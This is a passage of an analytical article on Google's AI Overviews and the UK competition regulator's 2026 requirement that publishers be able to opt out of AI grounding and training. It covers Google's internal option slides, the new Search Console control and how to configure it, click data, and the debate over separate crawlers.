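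The CMA nevertheless considered the risk small. Google's index contains hundreds of billions of pages, so Google could usually replace a page that a publisher had withdrawn. It could pay publishers for anything harder to replace. The CMA recognised that Google might pass some of those payments on to consumers, but expected consumers to gain more from better-funded publishers. This reasoning is convincing for content with many substitutes, such as a cake recipe, but less so for an investigation that only one newspaper has published.

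Google argued that a separate opt-out would force it to keep recrawling pages as publishers opted them in and out, which would raise costs for both Google and publishers. The CMA said it had seen no evidence of this. Googlebot already returns to pages to check for nosnippet and noindex, and it could read another tag on the same visit. If Google let publishers set a site-wide rule in robots.txt, as it did with Google-Extended, Googlebot would not need to revisit individual pages.

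Google also denied that page-level opt-outs would solve the problem of inaccurate answers. Its AI can answer the same question differently each time, so removing one page might not correct a systematic error. Google preferred to rely on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that people use to report bad answers. Those buttons may well be the better way to improve AI Overviews as a whole, but a site's owner has a narrower interest. If an Overview gives the wrong oven temperature and links to the cookery site as its source, the owner wants the site no longer named as the source of the mistake, and withdrawing the page would achieve that.

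### The free-riding argument

Google described splitting Google-Extended into separate controls for training and grounding as a "free-rider's charter". A publisher could then allow grounding, which can bring it links and visitors, but refuse the training that makes the product possible.

The CMA decided not to require the split, although it did not adopt Google's reasoning. It said it was concerned about Google using its position in Search to compete elsewhere, and about publishers not understanding Google-Extended. It had seen no evidence that two controls were needed to address either concern.

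The free-riding argument doesn't fit a publisher that wants to leave AI Overviews, because the publisher would give up the links in them when it refused to let Google ground AI answers in its content. Google could still object that the publisher was taking visitors from ordinary Search while contributing nothing to the AI features. Publishers would reply that this was the original arrangement. News/Media Alliance (2025), an American trade association, told the court in the search case that its members supply content for Google's search index in exchange for referral traffic, and that Google also uses the content to ground AI answers. On this account, Google had added a second use to the exchange, and the publisher was declining only that use.

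Google's June arrangement with the CMA permits something close to what Google had complained about, but within Search. If Google-Extended covers fine-tuning and a different control covers grounding, the cookery site can refuse to let Google train its answer-writing models on the recipe and still receive links from AI Overviews. Google accepted this after warning against the same combination outside Search, which suggests that free-riding was not a decisive obstacle.

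### The six options of April 2024

Google made all these arguments to a court or a regulator after AI Overviews had launched. The internal presentation shows what the company was considering beforehand. Chetna Bindra, a product management director at Google, prepared the slides about a month before the launch. One slide lists six answers to the question of how granular the controls on Search should be for publishers. It uses the feature's name at the time, SGE.

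| Option | What a publisher could do | Could the recipe keep its ordinary snippet? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Leave the existing controls unchanged | Limit how Google displays its content, or leave the index | No, if the site wanted to avoid SGE |
| 2. Add no controls, but present nosnippet as limiting grounding too | Use nosnippet to limit both grounding and display | No |
| 3. Let publishers keep parts of a page out of the index | Exclude sections from indexing, training and display | Only from the sections left in |
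| 4. Let publishers leave features that give direct answers | Leave those features without losing snippets or ranking | Yes |
| 5. Separate display in SGE from display in the rest of Search | Keep content from appearing in SGE, while Google could still train on it | Yes |
| 6. Separate grounding from training for SGE | Keep content out of the retrieval that supports SGE's answers | Yes |

Options 4, 5 and 6 would have given the cookery site much of what it wanted. Option 6 comes closest, because it would have stopped Google from using the recipe to write an answer. Options 4 and 5 covered only display, so Google might still have been able to use the recipe without showing or crediting it.

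Bindra's deck recommended option 2, "at the minimum", as the company's "current product holding position". It advised Google to update its documentation before I/O, its annual developer conference in May, without announcing the change publicly. According to the deck, Google should make clear that nosnippet affected more than display, but should not tell publishers that it opted them out of training. The deck also advised against saying that nosnippet opted them out of grounding, "as this is evolving into a space for monetization", although an added note said there might be some flexibility on this.

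Press accounts differ on which option Google labelled "likely unstable". *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping as price of appearing* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that Google marked option 6, the grounding opt-out, as a "hard red line" and option 1 as "likely unstable". Search Engine Roundtable took "likely unstable" to refer to option 2. Tobitt's reading fits the recommendation better, since Google would have had a reason to move from option 1 to option 2 if it thought option 1 would not last.

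Bloomberg Law's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options in AI Search* (2025) describes the red line more broadly, as requiring every publisher that wanted to appear in Search to supply content for the AI features too. That is too broad, because nosnippet remained an exception. The article also reports that Google concluded that offering a choice would make training the models in Search too complicated. That reason does not appear in the descriptions of the six options.

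Google's spokesperson dismissed the slides as an early list of options and told Bloomberg that they didn't reflect what was feasible. That is a fair point, because people can list an option before an engineer has checked whether it would work. The CMA cited the same slides as evidence that Google had been evaluating more granular controls since at least April 2024.

### What the slides reveal about motive

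The slides show that Google employees considered a grounding opt-out before AI Overviews launched, and that the recommendation was to add no new controls. They are much weaker evidence of the reasons for that recommendation.

The remark about monetization comes closest to giving a commercial motive. Tobitt writes that Google preferred not to offer an opt-out from grounding because grounding was becoming a space for monetization. On the slide, however, the remark is only a reason for Google to avoid describing nosnippet as an opt-out from grounding. It suggests that somebody at Google saw commercial value in grounding and wanted to be careful about public commitments, but it doesn't state that Google rejected option 6 to protect that value.

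It's also unclear whose revenue the slide referred to, but there are three plausible guesses. Google might have meant licence fees that publishers could demand, which would give it a reason to avoid strengthening their position. It might instead have meant revenue from selling grounding as a service to other companies or from advertising beside AI answers, either of which would give it a reason to keep as much content available as possible.

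The CMA had access to more of Google's internal documents, but the public version of its consultation doesn't establish why Google had not built a separate opt-out. It cites documents from the time of a decision that apparently concerned these controls, but what they showed is redacted.

### Market power and bargaining

There is a good case that Google had little reason to offer an opt-out, although its motive has not been proven. The CMA argues that publishers depended on Search, so Google could use their pages in AI Overviews without needing their agreement.

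The CMA contrasted this with Google's products outside Search. Gemini competes with ChatGPT and other assistants, and the CMA expected that competition to encourage Google to treat publishers reasonably. It saw no comparable pressure on AI Overviews and AI Mode. The CMA was discussing performance data, but the same reasoning may help explain why Google-Extended covered Gemini and not Search. OpenAI was already letting websites refuse its crawler when Google introduced Google-Extended. In Search, no competitor was large enough to put Google under similar pressure.

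Publishers mostly said that the lack of an opt-out weakened their bargaining position. A newspaper that can't withhold its articles from AI Overviews has little to offer Google in return for payment, because Google already has them. One publisher told the CMA that withholding consent was its main source of leverage. Brooke Hartley Moy, who runs Infactory, a start-up that works with publishers on AI, told Bloomberg that licensing content for grounding had looked like a promising source of revenue. She said Google had taken away one of publishers' "key chips in the negotiation".

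Trade bodies and newspaper companies also wanted to sell different uses of their work separately. The News Media Association called grounding, training and fine-tuning "economically different uses" and asked for a control over each. DMG Media wanted a separate crawler for each purpose, partly because this would help marketplaces where AI companies could buy access to content. These organisations stood to gain from the changes they proposed, while Google stood to gain from keeping its controls unchanged.

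Google pays for some content, and the CMA mentioned its 2024 agreement to use Reddit's content in AI models. The CMA expected an effective opt-out to give Google more reason to make such deals. If so, offering one would eventually cost Google money. The Department of Justice (2025) saw a further advantage to Google in the existing arrangement, arguing in the search case that remedies for publishers would also help Google's rivals get the data they needed.

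A reasonable objection is that Google had little to lose by offering an opt-out if few publishers would use it. Several respondents told the CMA that AI Overviews had become so prominent that publishers might feel unable to leave them, even with a proper opt-out. In January, the CMA replied to a similar point that even a rarely used control would constrain Google somewhat. A single cookery site would have almost no bargaining power, because Google could use another site's recipe, but a group of large news publishers might have a lot.

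### Google's defence of its existing controls

Google denied that it benefits from treating publishers badly. It told the CMA that it wants publishers to be innovative and produce good work, because that makes Search more useful. It also said it had every incentive to credit publishers prominently, particularly because the proposed opt-out would let dissatisfied publishers leave. This second argument is hard to use as a defence of Google's earlier conduct, because publishers did not have that opt-out then.

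Google also considered its existing controls extensive. It told the CMA that it had long supported meaningful control for publishers, citing nosnippet and Google-Extended as examples. After the slides became public, its spokesperson said publishers had "always controlled" how they made their content available to Google, and that Google had built AI models into Search for many years. In a post about the CMA's proposals in March, Google (2026) said it supported the goal of promoting publisher choice and control.

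A less calculating explanation is that Google thought nosnippet was good enough. Google also attributed publishers' falling traffic to older trends, citing surveys by the Reuters Institute and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that show people turning from news websites to social media over more than a decade. For example, 11% of British adults got news from TikTok in 2025, up from 1% in 2020. Google might therefore not have seen a separate opt-out as urgent.

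Google also disputed the CMA's finding that it supplied 37% of news publishers' online referrals. It said the sample was too small and the method flawed, and cited an Ofcom estimate that online intermediaries, including search engines and social media, together accounted for 29% of the time people spent on news. However, Ofcom measured where people spend time with news, whereas the CMA measured how visitors reach publishers' websites.

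News traffic has long been declining, but AI Overviews could still have reduced it further. Google also had evidence from its own 2019 experiment that nosnippet was a poor substitute for a separate opt-out. Google may have sincerely regarded its controls as adequate, but it knew that nosnippet, the one that worked for AI Overviews, could reduce a site's traffic.

### Pressure from regulators and courts

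The timing suggests that outside pressure mattered. After months of discussion with the CMA, Google announced that it was exploring an opt-out on the same day that the CMA proposed to require one. But the CMA may not have been the only reason. Google was also facing challenges elsewhere, and the CMA's evidence shows that Google had been considering more granular controls for nearly two years.

In December 2025, less than two months before the announcement, the European Commission had opened an investigation into whether Google had used online content for AI in anticompetitive ways. Opening an investigation is not a finding that Google broke the law. In June 2026, the CMA cited the investigation as an example of the foreign developments it would consider when reviewing its own rule.

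Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google in the United States in September 2025 over AI Overviews. It alleged that Google used its power in Search to make publishers supply material for the summaries. The CMA had a similar concern, but it did not have to show that Google had broken any law before imposing its requirement.

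## The separate opt-out introduced in 2026

In 2026, Google added a Search Console setting called the Search generative AI control, which lets a site opt out of AI Overviews while staying in Google's index and keeping its ordinary listings. If the marmalade cake recipe's site opts out, Googlebot still crawls the recipe, and Google still ranks it and shows a snippet under its link. But Google no longer gives the recipe to the model that writes AI Overviews or links to it in them.

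Nosnippet kept a page's text from the model, but it also removed the description under the page's link. The new control separates these two effects, and Google added it without building a second crawler. This supports the view that the obstacle was publishers' lack of control over one use of pages Google had already collected, rather than the shared crawler.

### From announcement to worldwide release

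On 28 January 2026 Google was "exploring" an opt-out, and on 18 March it said it was developing one. On 3 June Google began testing a toggle in Search Console with some website owners in the UK. The CMA imposed its publisher conduct requirement the same day.

The test soon spread beyond Britain. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* quotes several people who found the setting on American sites. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reproduces Google's note that it had rolled out the control "to all websites worldwide" as of 31 August.

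The worldwide release came about seven months after the January announcement and less than three months after the first public test. Google may have started the work before January, so these dates don't show how long the control took to build.

### How to use the control

Search Console divides websites into properties. A property can be a whole domain, such as example.com, or every page whose address begins in a certain way, such as `https://example.com/recipes/`. In July 2026, Google gave these instructions on its help page:

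1. Open the property in Search Console, go to Settings and select "Search generative AI control".
2. Choose whether to include the site's links and content in the AI features, exclude them, or inherit the choice from a parent property.
3. Allow a few days for the change to take effect. Google excludes most content within one or two days of the change going live, but caching can delay some of it.

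Sites are included in the AI features by default. The control covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover, and Google expects the list to change as it develops Search. It does not cover the Gemini app, which remains under Google-Extended.

The setting also takes effect faster than nosnippet. Google stores the choice in Search Console, so it apparently doesn't have to wait for Googlebot to revisit each page.

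Google lists some exceptions. The control doesn't override a publisher's decision to take part in services such as Google Ads or Merchant Center, which shops use to send Google their product data. If the cookery site also lists cake tins in Merchant Center, opting out may not keep the tins out of AI answers. Google may still use the site's pages to help its systems understand the language of searches and web pages.

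### Settings for part of a site

A property that inherits its setting follows the closest parent with a setting of its own. Suppose the cookery site wants to withhold its recipes but keep its restaurant reviews in AI Overviews. It could exclude the whole domain and then include the reviews:

| Property | Choice in Search Console | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | Exclude | Excluded |
| `https://example.com/recipes/` | Inherit | Excluded, like the domain |
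| `https://example.com/reviews/` | Include | Included |
| `https://example.com/reviews/london/` | Inherit | Included, like the other reviews |

It could also leave the domain included and exclude only the recipes directory. Either way, the site's addresses must be organised to match the choice. If the recipes and reviews sit directly under `https://example.com/`, no directory contains only the recipes.

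Owners also need to check which addresses a property covers. Google treats `https://www.example.com/` and `https://example.com/` as separate properties, and neither is the parent of the other. An owner who excludes only the first could leave pages at the second in AI Overviews. Excluding the domain property, `example.com`, covers both unless one of them has its own setting.

The owner of a child property can override the parent's choice. If the cookery site lets an outside agency manage its reviews section in Search Console, the agency may be able to opt that section back in. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice* that owners of the top-level domain now see a notification on the control's page when a child property overrides their setting.

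### What the CMA required

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* sets out the binding rule of 3 June 2026. The rule was the first conduct requirement the CMA had imposed on any company, and it runs until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

Google must give publishers effective controls to withhold their content from both training and grounding, inside and outside Search. For grounding inside Search, publishers must be able to withhold a directory or a single page. Google must also extend the controls as its AI services develop.

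In its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, which explain how it expects Google to comply, the CMA says that training includes fine-tuning and that it expects publishers to refuse both through Google-Extended. A cookery site that wants to stay in Search but refuse all these AI uses therefore needs two controls. It has to opt out in Search Console to stop grounding in Search, and disallow Google-Extended to stop training and grounding in products such as the Gemini app.

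Google must not get around a publisher's choice by obtaining the same content elsewhere, for example by knowingly paying another company to crawl the site. It may still use open-source datasets if the content in them was obtained legally. Many respondents to the consultation saw this as a loophole, and some pointed out that the legality of such datasets is often disputed. The CMA replied that these datasets are available to anyone, and that its requirement applies to content Google collects by crawling the open web for Search.

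The requirement also forbids Google to penalise publishers for opting out, for example by moving them down the ordinary results. The CMA adds in its notes that a publisher should not lose "features such as snippets", the loss that made nosnippet so damaging. But Google may still promote the benefits of its AI features to publishers and negotiate deals with them over how they use the controls.

Most of the requirement applies only to AI answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. The ban on penalties also applies in other countries. The CMA added the ban because a publisher might fear that Google would lower its ranking elsewhere if it opted out in the UK.

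### What Google had delivered by the deadline

Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply with everything except the page-level control, which is due by 3 March 2027. A few publishers had thought even six months was too long, because they expected the control to build on systems Google already had.

| What the CMA required | What Google offered by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Control over grounding in Search for a directory | The Search Console setting, worldwide since 31 August |
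| Control over grounding in Search for a single page | Due by 3 March 2027 |
| Control over training, including fine-tuning | Google-Extended |
| Figures on how people engage with a publisher's content in AI features | Impressions from June, with clicks and click-through rates rolling out from 1 December |
| Explanations of the controls and of how Google uses content | New documentation on training, grounding and Google-Extended from 24 November |

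*Google Reveals AI Click Data & How It Picks Sources* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google had also published documentation on how its AI search chooses pages. This is close to another of the CMA's demands, that Google explain how it decides which sources to credit.

Going by these dates, Google delivered the part that mattered most to the cookery site three months early and started supplying click data two days before the deadline. It is up to the CMA to judge whether all this complies with the requirement.

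Publishers that want to withhold single pages still have to use the older tags. *Google Updates Control What You Share With Google Search Doc* (Schwartz, 2026) describes an October update in which Google listed the new control alongside the existing robots meta tag, data-nosnippet and X-Robots-Tag header. If the cookery site found a dangerous mistake in one recipe, it would have to either exclude every recipe in that directory or remove that one recipe's snippet.

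The page-level control could still change form. Some publishers wanted one that software could operate automatically and that worked with other companies' tools. Google told the CMA that requiring this would be disproportionate. The CMA responded by requiring the control to be "effective" and "efficient", and said it would reconsider the rule if an industry standard emerged. The shared robots.txt signal that Google plans to support in 2027 would not meet this need, because it covers only training. According to Schwartz, discussions about the rest of the proposed standard are continuing.

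### The figures a publisher needs to decide

When the opt-out arrived in June, publishers had little information about what they would lose by using it. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced reports on impressions, the number of times people saw a site's links in the AI features. Southern's *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (2026) pointed out that the click data publishers needed to decide whether to opt out was still missing.

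Google began adding clicks on 1 December. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the new reports, which also group searches into topics. Google said privacy concerns prevented it from showing individual queries. The cookery site may therefore learn that people find it through AI answers about baking, but not how often they asked about marmalade cake.

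Google also announced that half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI features get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. The overall rate is an easy benchmark to beat because it includes appearances far down the results, where few people click. A better comparison would be with the clicks that the site's ordinary link would have received without an AI Overview.

Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, checked Google's claim against sites whose data he could see. Most did not have a higher click-through rate in the AI features. Between the two periods he compared, AI impressions in Search rose on every site, while click-through rates fell on most. He warned that his sites were not representative of the web, so this doesn't refute Google's claim. He also noted that the reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced.

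The control can help answer that question because it does not affect snippets. The cookery site could exclude its cake recipes, leave its bread recipes in, and compare the two directories over several months. Total clicks might fall simply because the links in AI answers had gone, so the site would need to measure clicks from ordinary results separately.

Evidence on uptake should come through the CMA. Google has to report on publishers' use of each control every six months for the first year, and normally once a year after that. The CMA expects to require Google to publish a summary or a non-confidential version of each report. It also plans to examine which kinds of publisher opt out and what stops others from doing so. Low uptake alone would be hard to interpret, since a publisher might stay in because it values the AI features or because it feels unable to leave.

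### A control over use or separate crawlers

Many publishers had instead wanted Google to use separate crawlers for ordinary Search and generative AI. The BBC, DMG Media, Guardian Media Group and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare were among those that told the CMA this would be more effective than better controls.

Their case rested partly on what publishers can check for themselves. With separate crawlers, the cookery site's server logs would show which one had fetched the marmalade cake recipe, and the server could refuse requests from the AI crawler. With the Search Console setting, Googlebot makes the same visits whether or not the site has opted out. The owner can check that impressions in the AI report have stopped and that AI Overviews no longer link to the site, but neither check would reveal whether Google had used the recipe without linking to it.

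The CMA accepted that separate crawlers would give publishers more data, but not that they would make Google's compliance more certain. Google would still have copies of publishers' pages from its Search crawler, and someone would still have to make sure that it didn't pass them to its AI systems. Server logs can't show what happens inside Google. The CMA judged the two designs comparably effective because both depended on its own monitoring.

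This is a strong argument, but it depends on good monitoring. Several respondents wanted an independent audit before the new system began, while Google called a third-party audit inefficient and disproportionate. The CMA decided not to require one at the start. It will rely on Google's compliance reports and its own powers to demand information, and it can commission an expert report if it becomes concerned.

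Cost was the deciding factor in the choice between the two designs. Google called crawler separation an extreme structural remedy that would seriously disrupt Search without benefiting consumers. DMG Media and Guardian Media Group replied that a second crawler would not noticeably increase the load on their own servers. The CMA answered that even a small cost per site adds up to a large one across all the sites in Google's index.

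Critics also pointed out that Google already runs several crawlers and that Microsoft and OpenAI use separate ones. The CMA thought Google's smaller crawlers were a poor guide to the cost of crawling the whole web twice. According to figures it cited for May 2025, Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling, Google's image crawler for 3.3%, and its other crawlers for 4.3%. The CMA treated Google's cost estimates as a useful indication of scale and concluded that improved controls would be materially cheaper than crawling twice.

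Some publishers also preferred separate crawlers because they thought these would work better with outside tools and content marketplaces. News/Media Alliance considered crawler separation the most proportionate remedy, and Cloudflare thought controls would be more complex. However, Cloudflare and the European Publishers Council recognised that well-designed controls could help publishers.

For the cookery site's immediate purpose, the new setting does what a separate AI crawler would have done. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether publishers should have to trust Google and the CMA to make sure it works.

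### The new control against the test

As Google describes it, the control meets the first condition for a working opt-out. In the features it covers, Google doesn't use an excluded site's content as input for AI answers or link to the site. The exceptions for services such as Merchant Center matter more to shops than to a site that only publishes recipes.

The setting also meets the second condition, because the ordinary listing keeps its snippet. Google says the setting does not affect whether a page appears in other parts of Search. In the UK, a CMA rule also bars Google from changing how it displays a publisher's listings in response to an opt-out.

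The ranking condition is harder to confirm. Google says it does not use the choice as a ranking signal outside the AI features, and the CMA forbids it from penalising publishers that opt out. But in its final notes, as in its January draft, the CMA recognises that Google may not be able to prevent every indirect effect on ranking. Such an effect seems less likely than with nosnippet, because the listing looks the same and searchers have the same reasons to click. On the available evidence the control meets the condition, though publishers can't confirm this from outside.

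### What publishers still give up

An excluded site gets no visits from links inside the AI features. The cookery site in the earlier example, which had 100,000 monthly clicks before AI Overviews, would lose roughly 2% of its current clicks by opting out. After Overviews appeared, it had 86,000 clicks from ordinary results, including 16,000 from searches with an Overview. Pew found about one click inside the summary for every eight on ordinary results, which would give the site another 2,000 clicks from Overviews. Opting out would remove those 2,000 clicks, while losing 20% of ordinary clicks through nosnippet would remove more than 17,000.

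A site that Google cites unusually often would lose more by opting out, and Google has added more links to its AI answers since Pew collected its data. A site may also gain little by opting out, because Google can still show an Overview built from other sites.

Publishers must also make one choice for all the AI features in Search. DMG Media and the Professional Publishers Association warned that publishers might feel they had to stay in AI Overviews because the feature is so prominent, and would then have to accept AI Mode as well. The CMA accepted that separate controls could also work but did not require them.

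Opting out does not remove content from models that Google has already trained. If Google used the marmalade cake recipe to fine-tune a model in 2025, disallowing Google-Extended in 2026 can only keep the recipe out of later training. The CMA states in its notes that Google doesn't have to remove such content from models it has already trained. Past training matters less for traffic than grounding does.

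Some respondents objected to the idea of an opt-out. DMG Media, Movement for an Open Web and the Music Publishers Association wanted Google to ask permission before using publishers' content in generative AI. In a joint response, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen argued for compulsory licensing. They argued that Google's bargaining power had undermined the EU's copyright directive, which gave publishers a right to refuse or to demand a fee.

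On 19 May 2026, two weeks before the CMA's decision, Google announced more AI features for Search, including agents that can carry out tasks for users. The CMA said it would monitor these changes and, if necessary, bring forward additional measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value" between Google and publishers.
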